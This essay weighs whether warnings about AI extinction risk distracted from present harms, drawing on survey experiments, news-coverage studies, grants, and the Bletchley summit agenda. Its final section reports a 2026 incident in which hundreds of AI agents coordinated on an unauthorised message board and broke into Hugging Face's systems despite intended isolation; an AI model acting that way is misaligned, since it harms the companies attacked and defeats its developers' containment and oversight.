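One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. That is a reason to check the reasoning, but many of the critics have a stake too. Gebru's research institute, for example, works on present harms.

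### Replies, and the critics' answers

Dan Hendrycks, who wanted governments to deal with both kinds of risk, said at the time that neglecting either would be reckless, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that concern about extinction can increase concern about other risks, because people who ask how AI could cause a catastrophe have to consider many kinds of failure and misuse. Even Richards and colleagues grant that talk of rogue AI draws attention to AI safety, though they fear it may backfire.

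The critics' best answer, which the *Undark* article gives, is that the Statement asked for extinction to be a "global *priority*". Making something a priority means ranking it above other things, and a government will do less about the concerns it ranks lowest. This is a good reply to anyone who says there is no trade-off at all. It is weaker against the wording of the Statement, which asked for extinction to rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention bias or surveillance. Richards and colleagues add that prioritising extinction may get in the way of work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They offer little defence of this. If attention is finite, then time a regulator spends on hiring software is also time not spent on superintelligence.

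Other defenders reply that the same measures can deal with both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article in *TIME*, argued that tackling AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. Lazar and colleagues were close to this view when they called for institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare people for new ones. Richards and colleagues accept it in some cases, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, but their example of open release suggests that it will not hold in every case. Whether a rule serves both purposes depends on its details. A law that makes companies test their models before release would do so if the tests covered discrimination as well as biological weapons, but the critics' objection would have merit if the tests covered only weapons.

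The philosopher Huw Price replied differently to Nature's editors. In an early draft, he noted that he was a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Price, 2023). The published version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), rests on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail.

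Price suggests holding AI to a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He argues that this puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to set extinction risk aside. He thinks Nature's editors lacked the expertise to be so certain when they dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives", and he calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

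Richards and colleagues had already objected to this kind of reasoning. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely hell is, because hell would be infinitely bad and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite one. They note that societies spend little on stopping asteroids, which could also end humanity, because a strike is so unlikely. Price answers that people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". By comparing AI to asteroids, the critics also assume that the danger from AI is similarly remote, which is what they need to prove.

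Price's principle gives a reason to take extinction risk seriously, but it does not settle how much money or attention the risk should get compared with other problems. That depends partly on how likely extinction is. If AI had a one in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 800 lives, and many existing problems are worse. At one in 100, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and few problems would come close. Someone could therefore accept everything Price says about risk and still agree with Lazar and colleagues about what to do first.

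### Whether the risk is real, and whether talking about it distracts

Many critics claimed both that extinction risk is negligible and that discussing it distracts from present harms. They included Whittaker, Gomez, Mittelstadt and Wachter, and Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist who told the Science Media Centre that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Either claim can be true without the other. Even extensive discussion of a negligible risk might not harm work on bias, while discussion of a serious risk might crowd that work out.

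Some people separated the question of whether extreme AI risks are real from the question of how much attention they deserve. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Statement and regretted it within two days, but in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) he still thought people should worry about catastrophes that AI and robots might cause. That October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) advised readers to take extreme scenarios seriously without letting them become a distraction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) treats the long-term threat as real but recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Andreessen, by contrast, had little sympathy for people who worried about either extinction or bias.

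The word "distraction" tends to blur the difference between saying that extinction talk takes attention from present harms and saying that it deserves that attention less. If researchers proved that the Statement had cut the time British officials spent on facial recognition, Aitken would call that a distraction. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in 10 might regret the loss but think the officials had chosen correctly. Data on attention and money can show whether one concern displaced another, but calling the result a distraction also requires a view on how likely extinction is.

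## Testing the argument: public concern, news, policy and money

Hardly anyone on either side of the distraction argument offered data in the summer of 2023. Researchers have since collected some on public opinion, news coverage, web searches, grants and policy. Most of this data counts against the argument, though each kind tests only part of it. The best evidence for the argument is the agenda of Sunak's summit.

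### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The most direct test is a set of three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they asked whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

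Some participants read five headlines with their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that the topic would vary but not the tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened, and in June they asked all three questions. The table shows the change in average ratings among people who had read the extinction headlines.

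| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* (5-point scale), +0.31 (10-point) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 (5-point scale), +0.14 (10-point) |
| Likelihood of present harms (10-point scale) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (10-point scale) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

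An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant (P < 0.05) after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The February ratings used a five-point scale.

As expected, the headlines made people more concerned about extinction risk. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. In February the capability rating rose instead, as if reading about one danger from AI had made people warier of the others. That effect was weaker in June and no longer statistically significant.

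The exception is the −0.42 from May. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, as the critics would predict. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold, which is not enough on its own to dismiss the result. A better reason for doubt is that it did not replicate in June, when the same question produced a small change in the opposite direction (+0.11) that was far from significant. The June figure is also more reliable, because there were more participants and each rated every statement, whereas in May each person rated only one statement of each kind.

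But the June participants were all American, and half of those in May were British. Hoes and Gilardi do not give separate results for the two countries in the article, so British readers may have reacted differently. I doubt they did, but nobody has ruled it out.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing present harms, but thought the two kinds would be about equally serious. A year of heavy news coverage of the Statement on AI Risk and its signatories had evidently not persuaded most people that extinction was the main worry.

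The experiments are a limited test of the distraction argument. Participants read five headlines once, while newspaper readers in 2023 saw such headlines for months. The control group had lived through those months too, so its answers would already reflect any distraction that had happened, and the comparison would miss it. Rewriting everything in the style of the *New York Times* also removed the tone of headlines like those about Matt Clifford's "two years" remark.

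The larger problem is that Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion, while Richards and colleagues had argued that institutions have limited attention. A survey of the public cannot test that argument, because a respondent can give every risk a high score, but a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction headlines make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses, but they provide little evidence about regulators or funders.

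### How much of the news was about extinction

Two large counts suggest that extinction did not take up much space in the news, which it would have to do to crowd out present harms.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could count towards several categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%.

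The share for existential risks was higher in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%). Allaham and colleagues give no figure for Britain alone, but about two-thirds of the European articles they collected were British, so the British share was probably not far from 9%.

These percentages are approximate. Checked against the researchers' own coding, GPT-4o found 95% of the existential risks, but a quarter of the items it put in that category did not belong there, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The published instructions to the model also define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and a lack of fairness, which looks like a copying error from the category above. GPT-4o's coding seems to follow the category's name rather than this definition.

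The same team published separate British figures in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a different set of categories. Of the 2,114 British articles, 803 came from the Guardian, far more than from any other paper, probably because the researchers could collect only articles that were free to read.

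| Risk category | UK articles | US articles |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 10.9% | 9.2% |

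Extinction belongs mostly under system safety, but that category also covers AI that is unreliable or hard to explain, so the 18.9% does not measure coverage of extinction alone. The misuse category also ranges from scams to weapons of mass destruction. More than a third of the British articles came from the Guardian, so the figures reflect its coverage more than any other paper's, but the researchers do not break them down by newspaper.

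Both counts cover almost three years, and neither isolates May and June 2023, when the critics were complaining. A subject can dominate the news for six weeks and still make up 7% of the total. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) comes closer to the period. It compares articles from 18 popular news sites, including the Guardian and the BBC, in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

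Two of the team's annotators read 400 sentences containing such language to identify the dangers described. Both found that AI was the source of the danger about twice as often after the launch as before. Part of the increase came from specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Another part came from vague threats with no stated cause or victim, which rose from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Specific and vague warnings grew together while total AI coverage grew several times over, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention is fixed, at least in newspapers. But the articles end on 31 May 2023, one day after the Statement.

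### Searches and grants in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher tried to find out whether attention to extinction risk had hurt the causes of people who called it a distraction. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, and he thought each piece of his evidence was weak by itself.

He began with Google searches since January 2022. Searches for nearly everything to do with AI rose after ChatGPT came out, so a simple comparison would make interest in each topic seem to increase interest in the others. He used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. The model gave an estimate for each of 14 topics in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic normally vary.

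When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He treated copyright as the only possible case of distraction and pointed out that most copyright searches have nothing to do with AI. But "AI ethics" is another possible case in his results, because searches for it fell by 0.1, a tiny effect with a margin of error that excluded zero.

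The model works only if nothing else pushed interest in extinction and interest in the other topics up or down together. He admitted this was unlikely. A news event such as Hinton's resignation could easily have led people to look up Hinton's critics as well, and the model would then be measuring the effect of the event.

The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how long.

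So the leading critics' own organisations were raising more money than before. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the spring. The Ford Foundation was also unlikely to drop this kind of work, since it had supported it for years. The grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they cannot show what the critics would have raised if nobody had been talking about extinction. They also don't cover public money, where the trade-off is more plausible.

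### The executive order and the Bletchley agenda

The same researcher also looked at policy, particularly the executive order on AI that President Biden issued at the end of October 2023. The order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs, present harms that it would probably have neglected if policymakers had been preoccupied with extinction. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had complained in October that hypothetical dangers were drawing away resources and lawmakers' attention.

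*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, described the order as sprawling and specific on only a few points. One of those was biological weapons, where developers had to report models trained mainly on biological data at a lower level of computing power than other models. A critic could fairly reply that the order covered present harms but gave them less weight, because it addressed them in general language and set numerical thresholds for catastrophic ones. President Trump has since rescinded the order, so neither side gained much from it.

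The summit at Bletchley Park, which opened within days of the order, is a better example for the critics. An agenda has a fixed number of places, and the government gave most of them to catastrophic risks. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered the misuse of AI (for instance to make biological weapons), unexpected leaps in capability, and loss of control. People worried about extinction had been raising these risks for years. The fourth roundtable covered elections, crime, bias and inequality together.

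Before the summit, the UK government wrote in its introduction to the event that its choice of focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" of AI, including misinformation, bias and mass automation. It thought existing international talks and national policies were the best ways to deal with those risks, and it listed work under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere. The AI governance researcher found this reasonable, noting that environmental summits deal with climate change more than with litter because litter is a local problem.

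The comparison works better for some harms than others. A council's use of biased software to assess benefit claims is a local problem, but disinformation crosses borders as easily as a computer virus. The government's reasoning also depended on somebody dealing with present harms at home, but Sunak was in no hurry to legislate. Shortly before the summit, he questioned whether anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet fully understand, according to Computer Weekly. In the same speech, he promised that the new AI Safety Institute would examine every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

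Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, later defended the agenda to a parliamentary committee. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said he saw bias, discrimination and electoral interference as "dimensions of safety", and that people should think of all the risks as short-term. Those three issues were on the agenda, as he said, but only one roundtable in four covered them.

People at the summit did not fully accept the government's order of priorities. The summary of the fourth roundtable, published by the UK government (2023), called the risks to society from existing frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy". CSIS reported that participants in the session on loss of control thought current systems were fairly easy to control and did not pose an existential risk. Even so, the UK government recorded afterwards that participants had found misuse, loss of control and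 leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

Kamala Harris made the critics' case in a speech at the American embassy on the summit's first day. She asked her audience to imagine an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and said, "Is that not existential for him?" Most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley.

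The agenda shows that the government ranked extinction-related risks above present harms at its most prominent event on AI. It is less clear that this set back work on present harms. Sunak called the summit because of warnings about extreme risks, and without them there would probably have been no summit at all, even on present harms such as biased software. The critics' complaint is stronger if it is about the time of ministers and officials. They spent five months preparing for Bletchley and could have spent some of that time on a law, though nobody seems to have measured how much work was displaced.

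### Politics and AI agents in 2026

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on present harms from AI. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm does not list extinction among the campaign issues. If extinction talk had been crowding present harms out of politics, the effect should have been easier to see after three more years of it.

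WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, with hearings on how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, also expects more oversight from the Democrats, who won both houses. These are forecasts, and WilmerHale sells advice to companies worried about investigations. Still, candidates campaign on what they think voters care about, and the subjects they chose fit what Hoes and Gilardi had found two years earlier.

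Two of the original critics, Whittaker and Gebru, had talked about surveillance and racial bias, but neither topic is one of the three campaign issues. When the firm mentions tests for bias, it singles out models that repeat foreign governments' propaganda. Work on discrimination may well have lost political attention since 2023, but if so, concerns about jobs, bills and children are more likely to have displaced it than concerns about extinction.

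Events have also made it harder to say which risks belong to the future. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

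This was a present harm by any ordinary definition, since a company suffered a break-in. It was also a small example of what the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control had discussed as a future possibility. A rule requiring developers to keep their agents contained would now deal with something that has happened, whereas Richards and colleagues had objected in 2023 that rules against rogue AI would have to deal with hypothetical problems.

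The break-in weakens the version of the distraction argument that contrasts real harms with imaginary ones, although nobody died and it does not show that AI is likely to cause extinction. There is still a trade-off in other cases. Better containment of AI agents would not help someone the police arrest because facial recognition software misidentified them, and officials who are writing rules on containment may have less time to write rules on facial recognition.
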